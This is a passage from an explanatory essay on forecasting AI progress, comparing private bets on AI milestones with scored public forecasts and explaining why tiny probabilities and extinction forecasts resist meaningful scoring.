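Private bets are most useful for questions that no forecasting site has asked, such as whether AI could get an A on Caplan's midterms. Bettors who could lose money also have a strong reason to look for holes in the wording, as Moll and MacAskill did when they added the clauses on recessions and AI populations. A bet also records what a named person believes. If half of a site's forecasters expect AGI in 2028 and half expect it in 2060, the published median matches nobody's forecast, but a forecaster from one half could bet against one from the other on whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

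Forecasters whose predictions are scored can build a record even when no bet is available. Someone with short timelines could publish probabilities for 20 AI milestones every January. By 2031 she would have 100 forecasts that anyone could grade, long before a bet on 2040 settled, and she wouldn't need to find an opponent. Astral Codex Ten suggests using such records for distant questions, by asking the people who do best on short-term questions what they think about the long term. Superforecasters gave the olympiad a probability of only 2.3%, which is a reason to choose those people by their results on AI questions.

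Scores are of little help with very small probabilities. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores only 0.00008 worse on average, a difference nobody could detect in a lifetime of forecasts. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored properly at all, because as long as people are alive to score them, whoever gave the lowest probability will have the best score.
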